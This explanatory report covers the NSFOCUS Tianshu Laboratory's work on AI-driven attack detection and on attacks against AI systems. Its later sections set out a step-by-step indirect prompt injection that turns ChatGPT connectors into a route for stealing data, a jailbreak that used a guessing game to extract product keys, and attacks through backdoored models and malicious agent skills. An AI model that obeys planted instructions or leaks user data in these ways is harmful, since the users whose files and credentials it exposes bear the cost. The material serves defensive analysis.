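# The NSFOCUS Tianshu Laboratory and its research on AI and data security

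## What is the Tianshu Laboratory, and which work can be credited to it?

The Tianshu Laboratory (天枢实验室) is a research unit of NSFOCUS (绿盟科技), a Chinese cybersecurity company. Its researchers use AI to find and trace network attacks, and study attacks on AI models. Their other field is data security, including privacy computing, a family of methods that let several parties compute on data without showing it to one another.

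NSFOCUS was founded in 2000 and has traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since 2014. An older profile on TVOAO divides the company's products into two groups: detection and protection products, which spot and block attacks on websites, and assessment products, which search a customer's network for weaknesses and measure the risk. Detection and protection products raise far more warnings than people can read, and much of the laboratory's early research is about sorting these warnings.

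Tianshu has several sister laboratories. Xingyun (星云) works on cloud security, Gewu (格物) on connected devices and industrial systems, and Fuying (伏影) on hacking groups and their methods. In July and August 2020, NSFOCUS's Chinese technical blog published Gewu's analyses of KUKA industrial robots and of a file format in Siemens engineering software, as well as Fuying's series on the hacking group Darkhotel. NSFOCUS's *揭秘Lazarus组织最新活动中的新型间接命令执行攻击技术* (2021) presents Fuying's study of a campaign against security researchers, which Google had disclosed and Fuying attributed to the Lazarus group. In December 2021, the blog published a note on phishing with Excel add-ins from another laboratory, Tianyuan (天元).

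### AI for security and the security of AI

"AI security" can mean two different things. Using AI for security means running a model to detect signs of an attack in network traffic or system logs. Securing AI means protecting the model, its training data and the software around it from people who want to steal from it or make it misbehave. The distinction is common in the field. NICT, Japan's national communications research institute, lists "Security for AI" and "AI for Security" in its *Research Activities* as separate pillars of one research centre, along with trustworthy AI. NSFOCUS's *AISecOps Technology and System* makes the same distinction, and gives malware classification and intrusion detection as examples of AI used for security.

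The two jobs overlap because a detector built on a neural network is itself a model. An attacker can try to fool it with an adversarial example, which is an input slightly and deliberately changed to make the model get it wrong. Tianshu's researchers work on both sides.

Chinese product names can obscure whether a product uses AI for security or protects AI itself. According to Huanqiu's *绿盟科技重磅发布AI安全运营新成果,全面驱动智能攻防体系升级*, NSFOCUS's Fengyunwei (风云卫) uses AI to filter security warnings and investigate attacks. It grew out of the security language model that NSFOCUS launched in 2023. NSFOCUS calls it an "AI security capability platform" (AI安全能力平台), which sounds like a product for protecting AI.

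### People and outlets

The first traceable publications date from 2020. On 26 August, Zhang Runzi (张润滋) wrote a post about defending individual computers that started from Transparent Computing, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. NSFOCUS tagged the post 天枢实验室 (Tianshu Laboratory). On 7 September, Xue Jianxin (薛见新) described how to trace an attack by building a provenance graph from system logs. The graph shows which process, file or connection caused which other. NSFOCUS put the laboratory's name in the title of this post but not in its tags.

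That inconsistency matters for assigning credit. Other posts from the same weeks, such as Pu Ming's introduction to serverless computing, have an author's name but no laboratory tag, so a missing tag is weak evidence that a post came from somewhere else.

Zhang is the best documented of the researchers. XCon's *AI Native Security Application* (2024), which announces his talk at a Chinese security conference, introduces him as a principal researcher at Tianshu with a doctorate. He works on intelligent security operations, trustworthy AI and data-driven threat hunting, which is the search for intruders who have set off no alarm. XCon credits him with 18 papers, more than ten patents, a place in Beijing's programme for rising young scientists, and prizes from the city and the China Computer Federation. The announcement does not list the papers' titles, so readers cannot tell from it how many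 he wrote at the laboratory.

In issue 46 of its in-house technical magazine, *Security+*, NSFOCUS (2020) printed four articles under the joint byline "Innovation Center & Tianshu Laboratory". Xue wrote one, on scoring attackers with a graph neural network, and Wu Zijian (吴子建) wrote another, on rating warnings by the links between them.

Zhang Shengjun (张胜军) surveyed ways to protect APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. He covered the usual measures, including access tokens, encryption and limits on how often a caller may use an interface. He expected later systems to learn an interface's normal pattern of use and block use that deviates from it.

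The most ambitious of the four is by Tong Mingkai (童明凯), who compared network defence with a self-driving car. He argued that security products already do the sensing and scripted response tools already do the steering, but the field lacked the part in between that decides what to do. He placed network defence at or near level 3 on the car industry's 0-to-5 scale, where the machine drives under set conditions and a person takes over when needed. He had no measurements to support this rating, but he acknowledged that the analogy fails in some respects. Attackers adapt to the defence, security devices miss attacks and raise false alarms, and real attacks are so rare and so seldom labelled that good training data is hard to get.

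The four articles are surveys and proposals, and none reports a test. They show what the laboratory was thinking about in 2020, but not whether any of its ideas worked.

The Innovation Center appears to be a parent department with laboratories under it, though the bylines don't confirm this. In the same issue, authors from the Gewu and Xingyun laboratories also list the Innovation Center first and their laboratory second, while Liu Wenmao (刘文懋) lists only the Innovation Center. The four articles are at least shared work between the Innovation Center and Tianshu.

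Besides the blog and the magazine, the company runs a WeChat channel (绿盟科技研究通讯), issues white papers, and sends researchers to conferences. According to XCon, Zhang had earlier spoken at KCon, CIS and INSEC World. The company also produces academic papers. *AISecOps*, a page of NSFOCUS blog summaries, mentions work on attacker assessment and attack recognition that the Chinese conference CCNIS had accepted. The blog was still running in 2026, when NSFOCUS used it to announce an online launch of security products for agents, which are language models that plan steps and call other software to carry them out.

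### Three grades of credit

Several laboratories publish through the same channels, often under the company's name alone, so it is hard to tell from a work's subject who did it. This report therefore distinguishes three grades of credit: named, personal and company.

Work gets named credit when its title, byline, tag or text names the laboratory. The clearest case is Intel's *绿盟科技天枢实验室引入英特尔® 流量分析开发工具套件，打造针对 Web 攻击的 AI 高性能检测方案* (2023), a brief on a joint project. It has Tianshu in its title and opens with a quotation from Gu Dujuan (顾杜娟), a senior researcher there. The partners wanted to add a neural network to the rule-based filters that protect websites, to detect SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web request, and cross-site scripting, in which the attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers. Intel's software split the text of each request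 into tokens, and URLNet, a convolutional neural network designed to recognise malicious web addresses, classified the result.

For each type of attack, the laboratory trained the network on 10,000 attack records and 18,000 other records, then tested it on 2,022 attack records and 16,000 others. Intel gives an accuracy of 99.05% for SQL injection and 99.6% for cross-site scripting. If accuracy means the share of all records classified correctly, even a program that never flagged anything would score about 89% on this test. Intel calls the false-alarm rate on normal traffic low but gives no figure for it or for missed attacks.

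A bigger problem is that the records came from warnings NSFOCUS's own devices had already raised, so the test cannot show whether the network catches what those devices miss, which was the main reason for wanting the network. Intel advertises the system as high-performance, but the results include no speeds.

The brief is much stronger evidence of who did the work. But its main text credits the tests to the Tianshu Laboratory, while a footnote credits them to NSFOCUS, with the date 20 November 2022, so the same work can appear under either name even within four pages.

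Personal credit covers work that bears only the company's name but has an author whom another source places at the laboratory. The main example is the white papers on AISecOps, the laboratory's name for using AI to run an organisation's security monitoring and response. NSFOCUS's *AISecOps Whitepaper* (2023) was published in English under the company's name. The Chinese white paper on the subject has "intelligent security operations" (智能安全运营) in its title, and XCon describes Zhang as the lead writer of white papers on that subject. It is reasonable to infer that the laboratory had a large part in them. But XCon doesn't specify an edition, and a lead writer presumably had co-writers, who may have worked elsewhere in the company. Huanqiu's account of the three AI white papers that NSFOCUS issued between 2020 and 2022 credits only the company.

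Work that names only NSFOCUS is credited here to the company. One example is the NSFOCUS post *Building a Full-Lifecycle Defense System for Large Language Model Security*. A large language model is a model trained on large amounts of text that answers or acts on written instructions. The post explains how to protect one by deciding what needs protection, assessing the risks through compliance checks and simulated attacks, and then building defences from the computing infrastructure upwards. It attributes these views to the company with the phrase "NSFOCUS believes". The subject falls within Tianshu's remit, but that alone doesn't show that the post is the laboratory's work.

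Not all of NSFOCUS's AI research can be credited to Tianshu, because the company's other laboratories write about AI too. NSFOCUS's post *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis* credits Xingyun, the cloud laboratory, with its findings on five data leaks connected with language models in January and February 2025, although the topic seems to fit Tianshu's research.

The company's international site also makes attribution harder, because there NSFOCUS presents a single body, NSFOCUS Security Labs, which it dates to 2000 and describes as a centre for vulnerability research and threat response. Work that carries only that label could have come from any of the Chinese laboratories, so it can be credited only to the company.

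### Ties with universities

NSFOCUS funds outside research through the "Kunpeng" (鲲鹏) fund, which it runs with the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computing. In the 2024 call, CCF (2024) invited proposals on data security, AI security, cloud security, and attack and defence. Each project lasts one year and normally receives at least 80,000 yuan. Applicants must work full-time at a Chinese university or research institute, have a doctorate and a senior professional title, and submit only one proposal. A joint group from CCF and NSFOCUS brings in experts to review the applications.

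The fund is meant to serve NSFOCUS's products as well as science, and one aim stated in the call is to combine outside research with the value of those products. The terms of individual projects reflect this. For example, a 2022 project on detecting attacks on industrial control systems in the power sector was closer to a small development contract than to an unrestricted research grant. CCF (2022) asked for a working prototype with its source code, detection accuracy of at least 90%, a control algorithm that keeps the plant stable under attack, a technical report, a paper and a patent.

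Two of the four fields in the 2024 call, data security and AI security, match Tianshu's remit. But the call names no laboratory and doesn't define "AI security", which could mean either of the two kinds of work the phrase describes. The Kunpeng fund is connected to NSFOCUS as a company, and its terms don't link it to Tianshu specifically.

The same goes for two other academic links. NSFOCUS helped fund a survey of research on provenance graphs, the technique Xue wrote about in 2020. The shared subject makes a connection with Tianshu plausible, but funding the survey doesn't make it Tianshu's work. The head of Xingyun co-wrote a paper in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, a leading journal in the field, which can be credited to NSFOCUS and Xingyun but not to Tianshu.

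## How has the laboratory used AI to detect and trace attacks?

Much of Tianshu's detection research belongs to AISecOps. NSFOCUS gives the fullest account in its 2023 white paper, where it argues that companies collect far more security data than their experts can read, and that they can't solve this by hiring because experts are too scarce.

### AISecOps and the division of work

NSFOCUS divides security operations into four stages. In the perception stage, software merges records from different devices, removes duplicates and marks anything suspicious. In the cognition stage, it connects the marked events over long periods, traces them to a source and predicts what the attacker will do next. In the decision-making stage, it scores the risk and draws up a plan. In the action stage, it carries out the plan, for example by installing a patch, and reports the result. Each stage depends on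 the one before, so an early mistake can cause the software to block a connection unnecessarily.

The data comes from four linked graphs, which cover the organisation's own machines and their weaknesses, the behaviour recorded in logs and alerts, outside intelligence about threats, and general knowledge of attack methods. The links help show how much an alert matters, since an alert about an attack on Windows, for example, matters much less if the target runs Linux.

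The white paper has two ways of dividing the work between people and software. In one loop the machine runs all four stages by itself, which is the long-term goal. In the other, a person works with the software at each stage and corrects it. NSFOCUS considers the second loop essential for now, because false alarms, wrongly blocked connections and opaque decisions make full automation too risky where mistakes are costly. It borrows the car industry's levels of automation to measure progress:

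| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Supplies data but performs no operations task | Everything else |
| L1 | Helps with routine analysis and takes no action | Decide and act |
| L2 | Takes part in every stage, in certain single environments | Work with it continuously |
| L3 | Performs every task in all scenarios | Take over at critical points |
| L4 | Works alone in restricted complex scenarios | Nothing within those limits |
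| L5 | Works alone in any complex scenario | Nothing |

In a web version of the text, NSFOCUS puts current practice mainly at L1 and L2. That is lower than Tong Mingkai's 2020 estimate of about level 3, and more convincing, because the decision-making part was still missing, as Tong noted, and the white paper's definition of L3 requires it.

Tong also proposed that the missing part would first determine whether an attack was still under way or had already succeeded, search the logs for other infected machines, and predict the attack's next step. It would then choose a response, such as blocking one address, and turn it into a command for a particular device. A scripted response tool would carry out the command, and the measured effect would inform the next decision.

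### Why alert triage is hard

Zhang Runzi wrote a post about alert triage on the NSFOCUS blog in December 2021. Its summary opens with a complaint attributed to the USENIX 2022 security conference: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare.

For example, if a company gets 100,000 alerts in a day and 100 of them are real, a detector that catches 99% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 99 real alerts and 999 false ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged alerts, or about 9%, would be real.

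The detector is still useful, since it leaves the analysts 1,098 alerts to read and misses only one real attack. Catching that attack would barely change the share of flagged alerts that are real, which is 9%. For that share to reach half, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

The mix of data also matters when interpreting test results. In the web-attack test that the laboratory ran with Intel in 2022, about 11% of the test records were attacks of the type being tested for. On that mix, the detector from the example would flag about 2,002 real attacks and 160 other records, so 93% of its warnings would be right. That share falls to 9% when attacks make up one alert in a thousand. High accuracy in the Intel test is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms an analyst would see. The "other" records also included different kinds of web attack, such as command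 injection, so some false positives might have been worth investigating.

The white paper lists top-N recall, a measure better suited to triage. It is the share of real attacks that appear among the first N alerts on a ranked list. A team with time to read 200 alerts a day would set N at 200.

AISecOps is also the name of a module in ISOP, the company's security operations platform. NSFOCUS reports that the module reduced one day's sample of alerts from a telecoms operator from 19,228 to 1,770. It then grouped those into 164 events by merging alerts that shared an IP address, a triage model and a label, without dismissing any. NSFOCUS doesn't say how many real attacks were among the 164 events or among the 17,458 alerts that the module set aside. It also doesn't credit the laboratory with the module.

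### Ranking alerts with graphs

Two of the laboratory's articles in issue 46 of NSFOCUS's *Security+* propose ways to rank alerts. In one, Wu Zijian notes that a single alert often means little. A failed remote login, for example, may come from an employee who mistyped a password or from an attacker guessing passwords. Wu calls such an alert low-threat rather than false, since the login did fail, and looks for evidence in the alerts around it.

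He builds three graphs:

- **Assets:** each node is an IP address, or an address and port, and an arrow shows which one contacted which.
- **Detection rules:** each node is an alert, and a line joins two alerts that the same rule produced.
- **Payloads:** the payload is the content that set off the alert. Software extracts features from it, with text patterns or language processing, and turns them into a list of numbers. A line joins alerts whose numbers are similar.

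A pattern that recurs in the asset graph can show how a worm spreads from machine to machine. In the payload graph, similar alerts form clusters, and Wu writes that the outliers are often the serious threats. Looking for outliers could plausibly catch an attacker who uses an unusual tool, but it would miss one who copies the background noise of the internet, because those alerts would land in the largest cluster.

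An unsigned summary on the NSFOCUS blog describes a very similar method in which experts also review the alerts that the software rates as high-risk. They use their verdicts to improve the text patterns that extract the features.

Xue Jianxin's method is more elaborate and scores attackers instead of alerts. It joins a fixed graph of security knowledge, including catalogues of known flaws and attack techniques, to a changing graph of live alerts, and then works as follows:

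1. The software collects all alerts between a given attacker and target within a time window and puts them in order.
2. It calculates how often one type of alert follows another, and uses these probabilities to give each type a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its usual neighbours.
3. It treats alerts as words and a series of alerts as a sentence. A weighted average of the word vectors, in which common alerts count for less, gives a vector for the whole series.
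4. It builds a graph with IP addresses as nodes and these series as edges. Each address also has features, such as its location, whether it is inside the company, and how many alerts it causes.
5. A graph neural network with three layers compresses the graph, mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours, and then tries to rebuild the original.

Attacks are rare, so the network learns mostly from ordinary activity and should rebuild ordinary nodes more accurately than unusual ones. Xue uses the rebuilding error as the threat score. The structural error is the size of A − Â, where A is the table of real connections and Â is the rebuilt table. Training minimises a weighted sum of this error and the corresponding errors for the nodes' features and the edges.

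Xue calls the links from step 2 causal, but the probabilities show only which alerts tend to follow which. A port scan may often come before a failed login without causing it. The score also measures how unusual an address is, not how dangerous it is, so a new backup server could score highly on its first night.

Neither method comes with test results. Xue writes that the edge vectors could, in theory, also help to trace and predict attacks, but that real company networks are so complicated that he had found no representation that did all of this well.

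### Tracing an attack to its source

After picking an alert, an analyst has to find out how the attack began, which is the subject of Xue's 2020 post on provenance graphs. Guan Yingdan (关迎丹, 2022) explains in *面向攻击溯源的日志处理技术* that the links in such a graph also carry details such as the time, and that an analyst can follow them backward or forward. Tracing backward from something suspicious finds everything that could have influenced it, and tracing forward finds everything it could have influenced.

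Here is an illustrative chain of five events:

1. A mail program receives a message from outside.
2. The mail program saves an attachment called invoice.doc.
3. A word processor opens invoice.doc.
4. The word processor starts a command shell, a program that runs typed commands.
5. The shell connects to an unknown server, which sets off an alert.

The analyst starts at the connection and follows the edges back to the shell, the word processor, the file, the mail program and the message. Event times help rule out causes, since nothing that happened after the mail program saved the file can have caused the save. The analyst can then trace forward from invoice.doc to see whether any other program opened it.

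This works well only if each program had one input. Suppose the mail program had been running since the morning and had received 200 messages before it saved the file. An ordinary system log shows that the program received the messages and wrote the file, but doesn't connect the file to any one message, so all 200 are possible causes. If the word processor had opened ten documents, each from a different long-running program with 200 inputs, there would be 2,000 possible starting points.

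NSFOCUS's white paper lists this problem, dependence explosion, among the main obstacles to AISecOps. Guan says the growth is exponential in the depth of the trace, and that a single computer can produce up to 5 GB of raw logs a day. Men, Wang and Ye (2024) point out in *A PT-based approach to construct efficient provenance graph for threat alert investigation* that graphs with tens of thousands of nodes and edges are slow to search, and that coarse logs fill them with false causal links.

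One remedy is to record units smaller than whole programs. *APT溯源图构建* (cl0und, 2024) summarises several attempts in notes on a method called BEEP. Matching events by time gives only approximate causes. Splitting a program into threads, the separate strands of work inside it, fails when the program reuses the same thread for unrelated jobs. Long-running programs usually repeat a loop, handling one event on each pass, so BEEP treats each pass as a unit. If the mail program received the message and saved invoice.doc in the same pass, only one of the 200 candidates remains. If the user saved the attachment hours later, the software must also link the two passes correctly.

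Zhang worked on the same problem, focusing on the data. His August 2020 post discussed DARPA's Transparent Computing programme, which aimed to record in detail how the parts of a computer system interact. NSFOCUS tagged the post with AISecOps and advanced persistent threats, the long, stealthy intrusions that detailed records are most useful for tracing. In September 2021 he wrote a post for the NSFOCUS blog about dependence explosion in records from individual computers.

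Formal papers from the laboratory are harder to find, partly because XCon doesn't give the titles of Zhang's. *基于溯源图的网络攻击调查研究综述*, a survey of provenance-graph research by Qiu Jing, Chen Rongrong and colleagues (仇晶, 陈荣融, 2024), has a co-author from NSFOCUS, Xiao Yanjun (肖岩军), but he works at the company's Parallel Laboratory (平行实验室), not at Tianshu. The Intel test is still the clearest measurement of a detector from the laboratory, though the result is now old.

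Other researchers have since developed similar ideas. *融合溯源图与知识图谱的APT攻击检测模型研究* (An Yuan and Bao Yongqing, 安渊, 鲍永庆, 2026) combines a provenance graph with a fixed graph of threat intelligence, much as Xue combined live alerts with fixed security knowledge. Its neural network follows both the links between events and how an attack develops over time. On a public dataset, it classified attacks with 95.14% accuracy, though a company's network may have a very different mix of attacks and ordinary activity.

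Tracing a whole attack is still difficult. Lü Mingqi, Sheng Qi and colleagues (吕明琪, 盛起, 2026) write in *攻击技战术知识驱动的APT攻击路径推理方法* that existing provenance methods mainly find isolated events and miss the causal links between an attack's stages. Zhang Yan and Yang Xiaofan (张䶮, 杨晓帆, 2025) write in their survey *基于溯源图分析的高级持续威胁检测技术综述* that combining traditional and learned methods is an important way forward.

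### Explaining a warning to an analyst

Security analysts who review large numbers of alerts need to know why each one was flagged. The NSFOCUS blog has an article on explainable AI, the study of how to make a system's behaviour easier for people to understand and trust. The article covers the concept, why it is needed and the main techniques, then considers how they could make security tools more trustworthy. The blog's summary lists no author, so this report attributes the article to the company.

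According to the white paper, before AI is trusted with more of the work, a model should be able to explain its results, cope with changing networks, withstand attacks, protect privacy and make decisions that someone can audit. In *Countdown to GovWare 2023* (2023), NSFOCUS was cautious about letting AI make final decisions. For encrypted traffic, for example, the company thought that AI could process data and assist with decisions but wasn't yet suited to making the final ones.

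Provenance graphs are easier to check than the score from Xue's neural network, because an analyst can compare each step of the path with the logs. But the score combines several errors, and a tool could show which of them was large. The analyst would then know whether to look at an address's connections, features or sequence of alerts, though not whether the address was attacking anyone.

### A language model as an operating system

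In 2024 Zhang proposed rebuilding security applications around a large language model. According to XCon's *循万变·见未来* (2024), his talk reviewed research on "LLM operating systems" and set out a conceptual framework for one designed for security. An ordinary operating system starts programs and manages their resources. In an LLM operating system, the language model coordinates the work by processing a request in plain language, selecting which tools to call and tracking the results. If an analyst asked whether someone had broken into a laptop, such a system might fetch the alerts, run a provenance tool and draft a report.

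Zhang included a sliding scale for dividing control between people and the model. XCon's announcement doesn't list the positions on the scale, and the closest published equivalent is the white paper's L0 to L5. The division of control could presumably also vary by task, so that the model searches logs freely but needs permission to disconnect a server.

He named three risks, which the announcement lists without explaining:

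- **Programming language.** This probably refers to the use of ordinary language as a way of programming. "Block the suspicious machine" is clear enough for a colleague who knows which machine is meant, but a computer may pick the wrong one.
- **Hallucination.** The model may invent facts. In an investigation it could add a step to an attack that appears nowhere in the logs, and the resulting story might be more convincing than the true one.
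- **Failure under attack.** The model may stop working properly when someone deliberately tries to mislead it. Security tools are especially exposed, because attackers write some of the text that the tools have to read, such as emails and web requests.

Zhang's proposal is much less hypothetical now that agents already work in much the way the framework requires. Agents also make the risks more serious. An analyst misled by a model that only writes reports still has a chance to notice the error, but an agent with permission to act can cut off a hospital's server because of a log entry that never existed. One sensible safeguard would be to let an agent act only if a real log record supports every step in its account of the attack.

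NSFOCUS has still moved towards more automation. In April 2025, it presented ISOP as an autonomous security operations centre, or "autonomous SOC", and still cited too many alerts and the difficulty of analysing attacks as the main problems (NSFOCUS, 2025). Attackers have a similar incentive to automate. In *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure*, Clinton (2026) warns that attackers have agents too, and that AI models can now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Faster attacks leave less time for a person to approve each response, so defenders will be tempted to move towards the machine end of Zhang's sliding scale before they have dealt with the three risks.

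## What has it published on attacks on AI models and leaks of data?

The laboratory has published very little under its own name on attacks on AI models or leaks of data. The 2020 posts that NSFOCUS labelled as Tianshu's are about tracing attacks and defending individual computers. No known text naming Tianshu covers adversarial examples, prompt injection, leaks from language models or privacy computing. The closest is Zhang Runzi's 2024 talk at XCon, where he listed failure under attack among the risks of a security system built on a language model. NSFOCUS may have published other work on these subjects under the company's name alone.

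NSFOCUS has written about most of these subjects itself, mainly since 2025. The views described here are therefore the company's, except those in one study that it credits to Xingyun, its cloud laboratory.

### Adversarial examples

The web-attack detector that Tianshu built with Intel is an obvious target, since an attacker can keep rewriting a request until the detector misses it. *面向深度学习系统的对抗样本攻击与防御*, a 2018 article, traces adversarial examples to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that slight changes to a picture could make an image classifier give any wrong answer they chose.

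Let x be the input, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person wouldn't notice it. In this version, the attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead.

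One explanation for why tiny changes work is that they add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. Moving every input by 0.01, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the answer. Real networks are not this simple, and the 2018 article also lists extreme non-linearity as a possible explanation, so researchers had not settled the question.

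Security data needs a different constraint. A picture with a few odd pixels is still a picture, but a program with a few odd bytes may crash, and malware that crashes is no use to the attacker. The attacker has to choose the altered file x′ from T(x), the set of files that still do what the original did:

maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to x′ ∈ T(x)

An altered program must still run, which rules out most of the changes that work on pictures. Some changes can be much larger than in a picture, though, because nobody looks at a file's bytes and the attacker can add a lot of data that the program never reads. A rewritten SQL injection must also still work, so it has to be a command that the database accepts.

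Gu Dujuan of Tianshu said that the detector built with Intel generalises well. But nobody had rewritten the test requests to fool the detector, so its high accuracy does not show how well it would detect an attacker trying to evade it.

### Prompt injection

An application built on a language model usually combines the operator's instructions, the user's request and outside material, such as an email or a web page, into one input. The model cannot reliably tell who wrote which part, so it may follow text in the outside material that is worded as an instruction. *提示注入攻击与防御*, a chapter of an online Chinese handbook, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker sends the text to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants it in data the model will read.

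The model's permissions decide how much damage follows. One that can search files and open web addresses can give away a company's passwords.

NSFOCUS's *Prompt Injection*, an analysis from August 2025, includes a good example. OpenAI had introduced connectors in May that let ChatGPT read a user's files on services such as Google Drive. On 6 August the security company Zenity published a way to exploit them. NSFOCUS gives its defences as a general list, but most of them fit a particular step:

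1. **The attacker hides instructions in a document**, in tiny or white text. The operator can filter incoming text, and the developer can train the model on examples of injection so that it resists them better.
2. **The attacker shares the document with the victim.** Users can be wary of files from people they don't know.
3. **The victim asks ChatGPT for a summary, and ChatGPT follows the hidden text instead.** The application can mark clearly where instructions end and data begins, and process untrusted files in a sandbox, an environment cut off from everything else.
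4. **ChatGPT searches the victim's other files for passwords and keys.** The application can limit the model to the data that the task requires, and ask the user before it touches anything sensitive.
5. **ChatGPT requests an image from a web address that contains the stolen data.** The application can check the model's output for such links before it loads them.

The fifth step gets past a filter on web addresses because the image comes from a service that the filter allows. The attacker then reads the stolen data in that service's logs.

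Step 4 looks like the best place to stop the attack. If ChatGPT could open only the document the victim asked about, the hidden text could still take over the summary, but ChatGPT would find no passwords. This limit would make the tool less convenient, since many people connect their files so that the model can search all of them. NSFOCUS calls the case a leakage incident but names no victim, so it is better understood as a flaw that researchers demonstrated than as a known theft.

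### Why filtering the input is not enough

The same analysis also describes how researchers easily bypassed a keyword filter in July 2025. They got ChatGPT to reveal Windows product keys by presenting the request as a guessing game and using web formatting code to break up the words that the filter checked for. When they gave up guessing, ChatGPT told them the answer.

NSFOCUS recommends a security gateway between users and the model, but a gateway that checked only the user's messages would have missed the Google Drive attack. The victim typed an ordinary request for a summary, and the attack was in a file that ChatGPT fetched afterwards.

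Agents can be attacked in still more ways. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) covers 14,560 runs on an agent that could read web pages, open documents, call tools and load skills. The risk varied with the wording of the attack, the type of content that carried it, the file format, the skills involved and the agent's permissions, and the researchers found no single entry point to guard. One type of attack, labelled "fake_completion", succeeded 17.0% of the time when delivered in plain text.

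An attacker whose attempts succeed 17% of the time can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give the attacker about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.83¹⁰). A filter that halved the success rate of each attempt would still leave a chance of about 59%.

SQL injection has a cleaner solution because a programmer can send the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally dependable separation, so some researchers try to make the whole agent safe even when an injection gets through. The programmer Simon Willison, who has followed the problem closely, points to two 2025 papers on the subject, one from Google and one on design patterns by 11 authors from IBM and elsewhere. For example, an agent might lose access to other files as soon as it reads an untrusted one.

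### Leaks around the model and leaks through it

NSFOCUS gives details of the five leaks that Xingyun counted in January and February 2025. Outside security companies had discovered most of them.

| Case | What leaked or was at risk | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's database | About a million lines of logs, with chats and keys | Configuration: the database was open to the internet without access control |
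| Fake DeepSeek packages on PyPI, a public library of Python code | Passwords and keys of developers who ran them | Malicious software under a familiar name |
| "LLM hijacking" | Paid access to models, with over 2 billion tokens used | Stolen cloud credentials |
| OmniGPT | Data on more than 30,000 users and 34 million lines of chat, according to the seller | Unknown |
| Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | About 11,900 working keys and passwords | Website developers wrote them into public pages |

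NSFOCUS traces none of the five incidents to a fault in a model. Only the DeepSeek database incident was clearly a configuration error. In the OmniGPT case, the company suggests several possible causes, from SQL injection to someone deceiving staff, but has no evidence for any of them.

NSFOCUS's description of the Common Crawl case also seems wrong. It calls the leaked credentials "DeepSeek API keys", but its own examples are keys for Amazon's cloud and about 1,500 for the email service Mailchimp. The case is relevant to language models because developers train them on Common Crawl. NSFOCUS worries that a model trained on pages containing leaked credentials will learn to write passwords into code.

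Some of the advice doesn't fit the cases either. NSFOCUS recommends encrypting and masking what users type to defend against LLM hijacking. That protects conversations, but a thief with a stolen key could still run up bills that in some cases reached $100,000 a day. Temporary credentials, which the company recommends for the database and OmniGPT cases, would help more because a stolen key would soon stop working.

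NSFOCUS's *The Escalating AI Security Threat in the Cloud* (2026) examines 48 data breaches from 2025 and finds that 21 directly involved AI. NSFOCUS names four main causes: misconfigured cloud systems, design and permission flaws in AI components, prompt injection, and theft of model services. The company chose the 48 breaches as typical cases, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all breaches that involve AI.

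Data can leak through a model, and fixing a database won't prevent that. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2026) describes a leak that begins before a company downloads the model. The model's provider trains a backdoor into it, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The company then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on private data, and the provider can extract some of that data by querying the fine-tuned model. In tests on four models and two datasets, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the fine-tuning data in practical settings.

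This attack is close to poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training to change how it behaves later. NSFOCUS's closest publication on model theft is a post about research from August 2026. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and their providers send it to users only in encrypted form. NSFOCUS reports that MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and others found a way to steal this reasoning by replaying the encrypted blocks to another model. The flaw affected three large providers, including Anthropic. An attacker doesn't get the model itself, but could plausibly use the stolen reasoning to train a competing model.

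### Agent skills

In early 2026 NSFOCUS turned to skills, which are packages that teach an agent how to do a particular job. *Analysis of the Attack Surface in the Agent Skills Architecture* describes a skill as a reusable unit that combines reasoning steps, tool calls and a procedure. It compares skills with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools and manage calls to them. Skills give the agent expertise when it needs it, without filling its input with instructions at other times.

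That efficiency creates a security problem because someone who reads only a skill's short description can miss anything hidden in the full instructions, which load only when the agent needs them. A skill can also contain both text and code, which gives an attacker two means of attack. The fake DeepSeek packages worked only when a developer ran them, but a malicious skill could include instructions for the agent to run its code.

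In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a study from outside the laboratory, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills and analysed 31,132 of them for vulnerabilities. They warn that agents trust skills implicitly and that hardly anyone vets them. Installing a skill therefore deserves at least as much care as installing a program.

### The company's risk matrix

NSFOCUS tries to bring all of these threats together in its AI LLM Risk Threat Matrix, which it introduced in 2024 and extended in January 2026. The matrix has five areas (foundational, data, model, application and identity security) and covers the training, deployment and application stages of a model's life.

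NSFOCUS (2026) explains the extension as a response to a change in attacks. In 2024 the main concern was what models said. In 2025 it moved to the tools that models could reach through MCP. For 2026 the company's phrase is "intent sovereignty", which means stopping attackers from using what an agent sees to change what it is trying to do. The company added 14 risks:

| Area | Risks added in January 2026 |
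|---|---|
| Identity | Unauthorised access to a system through MCP; agents exceeding their permissions; agents with forged identities |
| Application | Four attacks through MCP tools; instructions planted in an agent's surroundings; unexpected code execution; injection spread across text, images or other media |
| Model | Banned content in mixed media; manipulation of an agent's goals; contradictory or false content across media |
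| Data | Errors that spread between agents through shared memory |
| Foundational | None |

The company's English makes some entries hard to recognise. It expands MCP as "Multi-Agent Communication Protocols", although its August 2025 analysis uses the correct name, Model Context Protocol. The "MCP Carpet-bombing Scam" is almost certainly what English speakers call a rug pull, in which a tool looks harmless when the user approves it and changes afterwards.

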